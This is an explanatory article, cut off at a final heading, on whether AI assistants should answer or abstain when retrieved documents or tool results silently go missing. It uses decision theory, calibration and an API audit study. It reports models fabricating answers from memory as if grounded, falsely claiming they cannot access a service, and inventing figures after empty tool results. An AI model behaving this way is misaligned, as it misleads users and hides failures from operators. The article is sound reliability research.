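# Should AI systems answer or abstain when their supporting context silently disappears?

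## How an AI system can lose its supporting context without an error

Many AI systems answer questions from material that other software fetches when someone asks, such as a shop's returns policy, the results of a database query or a medical scan. This material is the system's supporting context, which consists of the passages, tool results, files and images that a model receives with the question. Sometimes the context is missing, cut short or wrong, and nothing in the model's input indicates this, which is called a silent context loss. The model can still produce an answer, because it generates text from whatever input it has, and the answer may read exactly like one based on evidence.

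The alternative is to abstain, which means declining to give the requested answer and ideally giving the true reason. But a system that abstains whenever there is doubt will also decline questions it would have answered correctly. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long studied this trade-off as selective prediction and classification with a reject option. Silent loss makes it harder because the system has to choose without any signal that something has gone wrong.

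### Where an answer comes from

A language model learns by predicting a very large body of text, and some of the facts in that text are stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric memory is whatever the model can recall from its parameters without supporting context. Researchers test it with fill-in-the-blank sentences. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Dante was born in ___." A model that answers "Florence" with no document in its context must have learned the fact in training. A model can't be expected to recall a price that changed this morning or a stranger's bank balance in this way.

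The other source is the context window, the text (and, for many models, the images) that the model can refer to while it writes. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls it a "working memory", distinct from the training data. Instructions, earlier conversation and supporting context must all fit in it.

A model draws on both sources at once, and its wording may not show which source each fact came from. An answer is grounded if it rests on the supporting context that the model received. A model fabricates when it states as fact a value that this context does not support. By this definition, a lucky guess is also a fabrication, even though it would pass a test that only compares answers with the truth.

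Two kinds of system matter most here. The first uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the model's input. Suppose an online shop has a RAG assistant, and a customer asks how many days they have to return an opened laptop. The shop's policy allows 14 days for opened electronics. If the policy is missing from the input, the model has only its general impression of shops' return periods to go on, and it might answer 30 days.

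The second kind is a tool-calling agent, a model that can request that programs be run. The shop's staff might ask theirs how many laptops came back from Ireland last month, a number that no training text contains. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the process. The model writes a structured request with a tool's name and inputs, then stops. The application runs the tool and sends back a result with the request's identifier, and the model continues its reply. The result's content and error flag are both optional. A result with only an identifier is therefore valid, and the software treats it as coming from a tool that ran and returned no output.

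### One question through a fail-soft pipeline

Several steps usually come between the customer's question and the model's answer. Red Hat, a software company, lists the common ones in a blog article on running RAG systems: rewriting the query, searching by meaning and by exact words, re-ranking the results, then filtering and compressing them. Code then assembles the prompt by pasting the remaining passages into a template, and the model writes its answer.

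If the search service times out on the laptop question, the search code catches the error and returns an empty list, because its programmer did not want one slow service to crash the whole site. The filter, which removes passages below a certain relevance score, has nothing to remove and passes on the empty list. The template reads "Answer the customer's question using the shop's policy below", and after that line the assembly code inserts the policy text, which is now empty, and then the question. The model receives an instruction to use a policy but not the policy itself. It writes that the customer has 30 days, and the web server reports success. Every step after the search handled its input correctly, and the error lasted only a few milliseconds in a part of the program where nobody would see it.

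This pipeline is fail-soft, meaning it keeps running when a part fails, whereas a fail-closed pipeline stops or withholds its answer. Fail-soft design is often sensible. For example, an online shop should keep selling when its spelling suggestions are down. The mistake here is to treat the supporting context as optional too.

Sometimes the choice between the two designs is a single setting. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* documents a developer interface with such a setting, called "truncation", which controls what happens when input is too long for the context window. By default it is "disabled", and the request fails with an error. If it is set to "auto", the software drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, so the returns policy would be dropped first if it were at the beginning.

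Context can also be lost before anyone asks a question. RAG systems cut documents into short chunks, and *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this preparation can split the text of an answer across chunks, or filter it out, before retrieval begins. Text can also be lost when software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that a search engine uses to compare meanings. The embedding service of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, truncates over-long input by default and returns an error only if the developer turns truncation off. When a long policy page is truncated, the text cut from its end cannot affect whether a search finds that page.

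All of these faults look the same to the customer, who sees only a wrong answer from the model. Blaming the model when an earlier step failed leads to the wrong repair. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which describes a retrieval method, includes a procedure for tracing a wrong answer to the earliest step that failed. The procedure distinguishes a search that missed the right document from a filter that discarded the document after the search found it.

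### What reaches the model

To decide whether a system should answer, it is more useful to sort losses by what reaches the model's input than by which component broke. The model can respond only to its input, and very different faults can produce the same input. The shop provides an example of each kind of loss.

| What reaches the model | Example | What the input gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The template announces a policy and no text follows | A gap, provided the template mentions the missing material |
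| An empty result | The returns database reports zero laptops from Ireland | Little, since zero may be the true answer |
| Irrelevant passages | The policy on returning shoes | A mismatch of topic, sometimes a slight one |
| A truncated or partial result | The policy breaks off before the paragraph on electronics, or a list holds the first 100 returns of 340 | Perhaps a broken sentence, often nothing |
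| A plausible result for a different question | The number of laptops returned from all countries | Usually nothing |
| A blank or wrong image | A customer's photo of a cracked screen arrives as a white rectangle, or as another customer's photo | A blank is visible, a swap may not be |

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an empty result can be ambiguous for agents that use commercial APIs, the interfaces through which one program queries another. The query may have been valid but matched no record, or the server may have failed to interpret it because the agent wrote "vice_president" where the vendor uses "vp". Both cases can return the same success code and the same empty body.

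A plausible result for a different question is even harder to catch. For example, if an agent gets the name of a country filter slightly wrong, an API can ignore the filter and count every record. The number is correctly formatted and believable, so reading it carefully won't reveal that it covers the wrong countries. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request.

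Checking whether the context is sufficient, which is otherwise very useful, also fails to catch this case. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. The definition deliberately doesn't require that answer to be true, because a running system has no answer key to check against. The shoe policy is therefore insufficient for a question about laptops, but a worldwide count mislabeled "laptops returned, Ireland" counts as sufficient even though it gives the wrong answer.

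A model may describe an image it never received. An answer that describes or relies on such an image is called a mirage.

### Signalled and unsignalled failures

A tool failure is signalled if the response indicates it, for instance with an error status, and unsignalled if the response has a success status. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) divides eight kinds of tool failure this way. Server errors and timeouts are signalled. The other six, which return the status "ok", are corrupted values, empty results, redacted values, responses missing the necessary field, stale data, and responses that stop before the value.

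A signalled failure can still lead to silent context loss. In the laptop example, the search code received the timeout signal but did not pass it on. The signal reaches the model only if the software in between includes it in the model's input.

In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, an error signal can fail to reach the model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a tool error is sent inside an ordinary result, with a flag and a message that the model reads, while a protocol error goes to the application, not to the model. When a tool fails, the model normally receives a tool error. When the application fails to load a document, only a protocol error is possible, so the model learns that the document is missing only if the programmer has written the application to tell it. Developers have not always agreed on which kind of error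 a given fault should produce. According to a proposal to amend the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the older wording put "invalid arguments" under one kind and "invalid input data" under the other, so models lost feedback they could have used to correct themselves.

A system can also remove context deliberately and mark the removal. The feature described in Anthropic's *Context editing* clears old tool results from a long conversation to save space and leaves a placeholder where each one was. The information is as absent as in the laptop example, but the model has reason to run the tool again because the placeholder shows that something was there.

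### Four possible responses

When the shop's assistant doesn't receive the returns policy, it can respond in four ways. It can answer as if it had the policy and say, "You have 30 days." It can answer from parametric memory and tell the customer that it couldn't find the policy, that many shops allow 30 days, and that this one may differ. It can retry the search or ask the customer for more information, such as an order number. Or it can abstain and give the true reason, that the returns policy is currently unavailable.

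Joren and colleagues describe a similar ideal, in which the model answers correctly when the context and its own knowledge together allow it, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. The best fallback depends on the question and the failure. If someone asks where Dante was born, the system can answer from memory and say that it is doing so, but this is useless for a bank balance the model never learned. Retrying can fix a timeout, but it probably won't help if an API ignored a filter.

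The reason given for abstaining also matters. Sethi and colleagues imagine a banking tool that returns the characters "#Zx!!" as an account balance, with a success status. An honest report tells the customer that the service returned an unreadable value. A reply that the assistant is "not able to access account balances" also withholds the number, but it is false because the tool exists to read balances. A customer who believes this reply has no reason to try again later, and the bank will not learn that its account service is broken.

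The first response, answering as if grounded, is the only one possible without detecting the loss. The other three require the model or the software around it to have some sign that the context is inadequate. A detector that is too sensitive causes false abstention, where the system declines to answer even though the context was adequate and the model would have answered correctly.

### Measuring the choice

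AI systems commonly decide whether to answer or abstain using a confidence score, a number meant to track the chance that an answer is right. The system abstains when the score falls below a chosen abstention threshold.

In an example with ten questions, the model's score is 0.8 on five of them, and four of those answers are right. On the other five the score is 0.4, and two are right. If the system answers everything, its coverage (the share of questions answered) is 100% and its risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) is 40%. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers only the first five. Coverage drops to 50% and risk to 20%, but the system also withholds two right answers.

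The threshold works here because the score has two separate properties. It is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches the observed share of right answers, with 80% of answers right at 0.8 and 40% at 0.4. It also discriminates, meaning right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten questions give 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

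Suppose next that the five weaker questions lost their context but the score stayed at 0.8 for all ten. Six answers in ten are right, although a score of 0.8 implies eight. No threshold can help, because any level lets through either all ten answers or none, and the AUROC is 0.5. Lowering every score to 0.6 would restore calibration over the ten questions, but the system still couldn't tell the five stronger questions from the five weaker ones. Scores can also rank the questions correctly and be badly calibrated. If they were 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would let every answer through.

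A somewhat more realistic assistant is right 95% of the time with its context and 40% of the time without it, and it loses the context on 5% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 50 without context and gets 30 wrong, and it gets about 48 of the other 950 wrong. The questions without context therefore account for nearly two fifths of all the errors. In this example, a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and an abstention scores 0.

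Whether this assistant should answer or abstain on those 50 questions depends on three things. The first is where to set the threshold, which can be derived from the points at stake using Chow's rule. The second is whether models detect the loss at all, since several of the inputs in the table contain almost no sign of it. The third is the evidence on calibration, especially whether a score that a developer checked on questions with their context in place still means the same thing once the context is gone.

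## Deriving the abstention threshold from the costs of errors

A system that answers without being certain gains something if it is right and loses something if it is wrong, while abstaining has a fixed value. The abstention threshold is the probability of being right at which answering is worth as much, on average, as abstaining.

The usual way to find the threshold comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Worn type and electrical noise garble some characters, and the machine must either give its best guess or reject the character. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory, in which the designer gives each consequence a weight and minimises the expected cost. The resulting rule doesn't depend on characters, so it applies equally well to a shop's assistant.

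### Chow's rule

Let b be the gain from a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one, a the value of abstaining, and q the chance that the answer is right. Answering brings b with probability q and costs L with probability 1 − q, so on average it is worth

qb − (1 − q)L.

Answering is better than abstaining if this exceeds a. Collecting the terms in q gives q(b + L) > L + a, so the system should answer only if

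q > (L + a) / (b + L).

The assistant in the running example gains 1 for a right answer, loses 9 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining, so its threshold is 9/10. At that level, nine right answers offset one wrong one. No other policy can achieve a higher expected score with the same information, because the total score is a sum over questions and the rule picks the option with the better expected score for each. The proof in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) similarly minimises the expected cost one input at a time.

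Chow's rule is usually stated in costs rather than gains. A right answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The system rejects when the top posterior, meaning the probability of the most likely answer given the input, is no higher than 1 − c. A designer can find the c that matches b, L and a by using a ratio from *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018): the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of being right. A gain is a negative cost, so these three costs are −a, −b and L, and c is (b − a)/(b + L). Then 1 − c is (L + a)/(b + L), the threshold above. For the shop, c is 0.1.

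The table shows the threshold for five sizes of loss, with b = 1 and a = 0. The last two columns give the average value of an answer at the assistant's two levels of accuracy.

| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold | Value of an answer that is 95% likely to be right | Value of an answer that is 40% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | +0.925 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.90 | −0.20 |
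| 3 | 75% | +0.80 | −1.40 |
| 9 | 90% | +0.50 | −5.00 |
| 99 | 99% | −4.00 | −59.00 |

In the bottom row, even the answers with context lose points, so an assistant that is right 95% of the time should not answer such questions, however reliable its search is.

The threshold also depends on the value of abstaining, a. If an abstention passes the customer to a member of staff who can usually help, a might be 0.2, and the shop's threshold rises to 92%. If an abstention tends to lose the sale, a might be −1, and the threshold falls to 80%. The value can also differ between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a rejection cost that can vary by input, so a shop could set a low threshold for questions about colours and a high one for refunds.

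Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. Suppose the evidence gives a 55% chance that the return period is 30 days and a 45% chance that it is 14. A customer wrongly told "30 days" may miss the deadline, a loss of 9, while one wrongly told "14 days" only returns the item sooner than necessary, a loss of 0.5. If a correct answer is worth 1, the expected value of saying 30 is 0.55 − 0.45 × 9 = −3.5, and that of saying 14 is 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.175. The assistant should therefore give the less likely answer. When losses differ like this, a single threshold for the probability of being right is no longer enough, and the system has to compare the expected loss from its best answer with the loss from abstaining.

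In the simpler case, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, an 88% chance and a 96% chance lead to the same decision. A confidence score can therefore be rough at the extremes if it is accurate near the threshold.

### When nobody can name the costs

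Many teams can't say how many right answers would make up for a wrong one, but they can set a limit on coverage or risk instead. If a shop's staff can handle 50 of every 1,000 questions, it can fix coverage at 95% and look for the lowest risk. If it has promised its customers a certain accuracy, it can fix the risk and look for the highest coverage. Chow proposed a version of the fixed-coverage approach in 1957, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate.

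Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy has the same form under either limit as under explicit costs. The system answers questions whose risk of error is below a cut-off and abstains on those above it. It may have to answer a random share of the questions exactly at the cut-off. Only the cut-off differs, so a score that ranks questions correctly by risk works for all three approaches.

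The approaches can still treat the same question very differently, for example when it has lost its context. Suppose the assistant knows exactly which 50 of its 1,000 questions have lost their context, and the shop allows at most 10% of answers to be wrong. If the assistant answers everything, its risk is 7.75%, which is within the limit. The policy with the most coverage therefore answers all 50 questions from memory, although each of those answers is worth −5 at L = 9. If the shop tightens the limit to 6%, the policy with the most coverage still answers about 35% of the 50, chosen at random, because the limit allows that many.

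This happens because the limit applies to average risk, so safe answers lower the average enough to allow risky ones. Franc and colleagues show that the cut-off for a single answer is always at or above the limit on the average. Here it is 60%, ten times the tighter limit. A team that uses a risk limit should therefore set a separate one for questions that have lost their context, so that safe answers to other questions don't offset risky answers to these.

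Fixed coverage fails differently, when the search service fails more often than usual. If 200 of 1,000 questions lose their context and the assistant must still answer 95% of all questions, it has to answer at least 150 without context.

Whichever limit a team chooses, it can work out how many right answers it is treating as equal to one error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's 1970 relation between errors and rejections as a slope. On a graph of the error rate against the rejection rate, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold, measured as a risk. If the least certain answers a system still gives are wrong 25% of the time, abstaining on 100 more like them removes 25 errors and 75 right answers. A team that accepts this setting is acting as if one error cancels three right answers, or L = 3. If the people who handle complaints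 find that ratio absurd, the limit is in the wrong place. The curve flattens as the system abstains more, so each further abstention prevents fewer errors than the last.

### Telling the model the penalty

Software outside the model can apply Chow's rule by comparing a confidence score with the threshold. Developers can also tell the model the threshold and let it decide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most such tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the terms above, L and a are both 0, so the threshold is 0 and a guess is never worse than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining. The paper adds that retrieval does not remove the problem, because this grading still rewards a guess when a search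 fails to produce a confident answer.

They propose adding a sentence to each question, beginning "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then giving the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This reverses Chow's rule by starting with the threshold t and choosing the penalty that makes it the right one. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

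One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can use it. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is high and a bold model scores better when it is low, so neither is best at every setting. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every setting by abstaining exactly when its chance of being right is below the confidence target the penalty sets. This is called behavioural calibration, and an examiner can check it by comparing error rates at different targets, without asking the model for a confidence score.

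The proposal depends on models changing their behaviour when the penalty changes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* left open whether existing models do. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes this ability from a learned habit of refusing, and tests for it by varying the penalty while keeping the model fixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models prompts of this kind, one of which set the penalty at 100 points and told the model to maximise its expected reward. That implies a threshold of about 99%. The experiment is titled a "penalty-blind" prompting study, which suggests that the penalty had little effect on the models' behaviour.

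In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

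The same experiment showed how scoring affects which safeguards a developer will adopt. The safeguard had the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, it cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but with a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

If instructions have only a limited effect, a developer can train the model to follow them. In an early attempt by other researchers, the trained model abstained about equally often whatever target it received. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to how the training method rescales scores. The method samples a group of responses to one question and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average score from each, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the better responses more likely.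 Suppose half the group abstains and half answers wrongly. With a penalty of 1 the scores are 0 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 0 and −9. Rescaling turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training. It can have an effect only if the group also contains a right answer, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets without changing the threshold. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their small model's abstentions increased from about 19% to 49% of questions, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

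The average also hides a large shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified, one of the eight tests. Its questions cover obscure facts that a model must recall from parametric memory, so it comes closest to the situation of an assistant with no context. Accuracy there was on average 38 percentage points below the target, and a larger model did hardly better, at 37. Stating a target therefore seems to work least well when a system has silently lost its context, which is when the system would need it most.

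Kalai and colleagues concede in their 2026 article that real users rarely state a threshold. This is a fair objection to the proposal for ordinary use, but it matters less to someone building a shop's assistant, who can put the threshold in the standing instructions. Choosing the number is harder. They also note that OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but every threshold between 0 and 1 fits that ranking.

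### When the context may be missing

When context can silently disappear, q has to be the chance that an answer is right given what actually arrived in the model's input, not what the pipeline was supposed to deliver. For the laptop question, q is 95% if the policy arrived and 40% if it didn't.

*Nonparametric Classification with Missing Data* (Sell, Berrett and Cannings, 2024) studies a statistical version of this problem. Each training example includes indicators showing which of its values were observed. Missing values are set to zero, and the indicators distinguish them from true zeros. When a new case has a known gap, the task reduces to a smaller one that uses only the remaining values. Similarly, an assistant that knows its policy is missing can judge its answer as one from memory. In a silent loss, the assistant has neither the policy nor an indicator that it is missing.

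If the input looks the same in both cases, the best available probability is the average over them. For the running example this is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9225.

An accuracy of 92.25% is above the 90% threshold, so an assistant that cannot tell whether its context is missing should answer every question. Chow's rule gives the right decision for the information available, but the result is still poor. An answer with context is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, and an answer without it is worth 0.40 − 0.60 × 9 = −5. An assistant that recognised every loss of context and abstained would score 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 per question, while one that can't tell scores 0.225. Over 1,000 questions, the outages themselves lower the score by only 25 points, because 50 questions worth 0.5 each go unanswered, and failing to notice the outages lowers it by another 250.

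Because the average is above the threshold, an overall accuracy figure won't reveal the problem. But if the assistant loses its context on more than one question in eleven, about 9.1%, its average accuracy drops below 90% and it would do better to abstain on everything. A search service that fails a little more often than usual could cause this without anyone noticing.

Raising the threshold does not help if the confidence score stays at 0.95 when the context disappears. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. An AI system could similarly use separate thresholds for questions with and without context, but it would have to know whether the context was present.

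### When to heed a loss detector

Suppose the shop adds a detector that raises an alarm when the context seems to be missing, and the assistant abstains whenever the alarm goes off. The detector's hit rate, h, is the share of questions with missing context that trigger the alarm, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of questions with intact context that do.

In 1,000 questions there are 50 real losses. The detector catches 50h of them, and each catch saves 5 points, for a total of 250h. It also stops 950f questions that had their context, each worth 0.5 points on average, for a total of 475f. Heeding the alarm pays if 475f is less than 250h, or

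f < 0.53h, approximately.

This condition is easy to meet. A detector that catches 80% of losses is worth using in the shop even if it raises false alarms on up to 42% of intact questions. The next table compares a more reasonable detector, with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, with the earlier cases.

| Situation, per 1,000 questions | Answers given | Wrong answers | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context never lost | 1,000 | 50 | 0.500 |
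| 5% lost, every loss recognised | 950 | 47.5 | 0.475 |
| 5% lost, detector with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 | 865 | 48.75 | 0.378 |
| 5% lost, no loss recognised | 1,000 | 77.5 | 0.225 |

This detector raises the score by two thirds, even though 95 of its 135 alarms are false. An engineer who saw only the alarm log might well switch it off. Abstaining when the alarm goes off is worthwhile if more than one in eleven alarms is real, because below that proportion the system would still answer at least 90% of the flagged questions correctly. This is the same proportion as before, because the calculation applies Chow's rule to the flagged questions.

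The condition is harder to meet when errors carry a smaller penalty or context is lost less often. At L = 3, an answer without context loses 1.4 points and an answer with context gains 0.8, so f must be below about 0.09h. The detector in the table fails that test, and the shop should ignore it. At L = 9 but with a loss rate of 1%, f must be below about 0.10h, and the detector fails again. The condition depends on the loss rate, which is hard to measure because nothing reports the losses and a team has to look for them.

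The calculation also assumes that false alarms occur on ordinary questions. If they occur mostly on questions with little or barely relevant context, the assistant would probably have answered fewer than 95% of them correctly, so abstaining loses fewer correct answers. An alarm can also trigger another search instead of an abstention. If that search retrieves the policy, a false alarm only briefly delays the customer's answer.

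### Answering from memory, and saying so

When context is missing, whether to abstain depends on both the probability of being right and the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a customer who is only browsing asks whether a laptop comes in silver, and the product search has failed. The model is 40% likely to be right from memory, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of L = 0.5. If a correct answer is worth 1 and abstaining is worth 0, answering has an expected value of 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.5 = +0.1, so by Chow's rule the assistant should answer. Even at L = 9, a model that is almost certain of Dante's birthplace should give it from memory.

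These calculations give an answer from memory the same value as an answer from the shop's records, although the customer may not. Someone who asks a shop's assistant about the shop's laptops will reasonably assume that it looked up the answer. If it answered from memory without saying so, it may cause a further harm that b and L don't include.

Part of that cost belongs in L. A customer who thinks the assistant has checked the policy has less reason to check it too, so an error is more likely to do its full damage. Suppose a wrong return period causes a loss of 9 if the customer relies on it and 0.5 if the customer checks and catches it. If the assistant says "I couldn't find our policy, but many shops allow 30 days" and this leads two in three customers to check, the expected loss from a wrong answer falls from 9 to about 3.3. The warning therefore raises the value of an answer that is 80%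 likely to be right from −1 to about +0.13, which makes answering better than abstaining.

The warning helps much less when the answer is 40% likely to be right, because that answer is still worth −1.6 with the warning. To break even, about 98 in 100 customers would have to check the policy themselves. A disclaimer therefore does not justify guessing when the stakes are high, particularly since customers who have to check gain less from the answer even when it is right.

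It is harder to say whether an undisclosed answer does harm when it happens to be right. The customer gets the correct information about silver laptops, but also learns to trust the assistant on evidence it did not have, and the shop does not learn that its product search is down. If these effects reduce the value of each undisclosed answer by d, whether it is right or wrong, the threshold becomes (L + a + d)/(b + L). In the silver laptop case, any d above 0.1 makes the undisclosed answer worse than abstaining. Adding a short note about the answer's source avoids this reduction, and the answer keeps its small positive value if the note doesn't make it less useful. L already includes the damage from customers acting on wrong answers, so d should not. The remaining harm is probably small for one question, but at low stakes the value of answering is small too.

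A note about the source is different from a note about confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes showing the complete response and highlighting the claims the model is unsure of. This lets a reader keep the reliable parts of a long answer and check the rest. However, if the model is confident in "30 days" because so many shops allow 30 days, nothing is highlighted, and the customer still believes the number came from the shop's policy.

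## Finding the places where a pipeline loses context unreported

Acting on a loss detector's alarms is worthwhile only if it catches enough losses to justify the false alarms, and the losses it can catch depend on the information it has. The software around a model has access to much more than the model's input, so a team should audit the pipeline before relying on the model to detect lost context.

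### The limit on detection

Suppose a team collects the inputs its model receives when context has been lost and the inputs it receives when the context is intact. Each collection gives a probability distribution over possible inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

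A detector that sees only the input raises its alarm on some set of inputs. Its hit rate, h, is the probability of that set under loss, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability of the same set without loss. So h − f is the difference for one particular set, and it can't exceed the largest difference:

h − f ≤ total variation distance.

A detector that decides partly at random averages over several such sets, so the same limit applies. A better model doesn't help either. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detectors of unfaithful reasoning, proves that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind will separate two cases that give a detector identical observations.

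Suppose that, for questions like the staff's one about laptops returned from Ireland, the database returns zero whenever it misunderstands a query. It also returns zero for half of the queries it understands, because many products have no returns in a given month. The distance is 0.5. An alarm on every zero catches all the losses (h = 1) but also goes off for half of the intact queries (f = 0.5). At the running example's figures, an alarm is worth heeding if f is below about 0.53h, so this one is only just worth heeding.

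If we compare only the queries that return zero, the model receives the same result whether no records match or the query was not understood. The distance is therefore 0 and h equals f, so no alarm can distinguish false zeros from true ones, and the shop has to treat every zero alike.

This limit doesn't apply to the pipeline, which also has access to the timeout, the length of a result before truncation, and the count that a query returns without its filter. The pipeline can also add a note to the model's input when something fails, which makes the two distributions differ and gives the model something to detect.

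### Queries that an API misreads

The SilentProbe study by Li and colleagues, from August 2026, measured how often APIs create this ambiguity and what predicts it. It began with published API descriptions, which anyone can check without calling the API. Each description includes a schema, a machine-readable specification that software can use to validate requests. A schema can list a parameter's permitted values (an enumeration) or restrict its format or range. Of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public documents, 7.5% had an enumeration and 15.2% had at least one constraint that software could check. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint appeared only in prose, which validators can't enforce.

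The researchers then made live calls. These four went to one people-search service, and all four returned a success status.

| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The vendor uses the term "vp" and writes a range of 51 to 200 employees with a comma. Errors show up only when responses are compared, so the probe makes three calls for each parameter: one without it, one with a valid value, and one with a variant that a model might plausibly write. It then compares how many results each call returns and which five come first.

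For company size, the base call is in the fourth row, the valid call in the first and the variant in the third. The variant returns the same count as the base call, so the server ignored the filter. For seniority, the valid call is again in the first row and the variant is in the second. The valid call finds records and the variant finds none, so the server treated an unknown word as a filter that matches nobody. If the variant had returned the same count as the valid call, that would have meant the server recognized the word.

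A team that uses this method should also use its controls. The researchers made each base call twice because live data changes. One query returned 3,216,043 records and then 3,216,042. They excluded parameters whose valid value made no difference to the results, and they repeated every rejected call because one vendor used the same error code for bad requests and for too many requests.

One study scored 219 variants on services from 27 vendors. Among the variants that servers did not interpret correctly, all 111 involving parameters with a machine-checkable constraint produced an honest error, while 44 of the 61 involving parameters with a constraint only in prose failed silently. But a single validator in front of all the vendors produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, and those requests never reached the vendors' servers. The result shows that a validator can catch violations of what a schema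 specifies, but it is weak evidence of how the vendors would have handled the same requests.

That validator belongs to Monid, an aggregation service. The researchers are affiliated with Monid and reached all the vendors through it. They disclose this and point out that the findings are unflattering to the vendors, not favourable to Monid. Still, a result that makes gateway validation look valuable is convenient for Monid, which runs a gateway. The services they tested were also not a random sample. The audit of public documents doesn't depend on Monid.

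Twelve models then used some of these services as tools. The description of one parameter, a person's department, gave "executive" as an example but omitted the other 17 accepted terms. The models chose a term that silently failed in all 88 attempts. When the description listed every accepted term, they failed in 9 of 178.

In 94 longer runs, the model received zero rows because of such a mismatch and then had to answer the user. It tried another value in 12% of these runs, which the study counts as noticing the failure, but it never recovered. Models looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted value was "it". In 41% of the runs the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Most answers included some hedge, but a user who reads "this may be incomplete" has even less information than the model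 had.

These percentages measure what happens after a silent failure, not how often one occurs. On two other vendors' services, none of the 355 tool calls silently returned an empty result. One of those services expected standard language codes, which the models already knew.

Copying the permitted values into the schema as an enumeration cut the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. A team can do this without waiting for a vendor by editing the tool definition its own model receives. The list must be complete, though. One car-sales service described a vehicle's condition as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models searched for "used" in 23 of 23 attempts and got plausible rows for the wrong cars. The three-call probe can't catch this error because the request is valid, even though it doesn't match what the user wanted.

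### Results that the software cuts short

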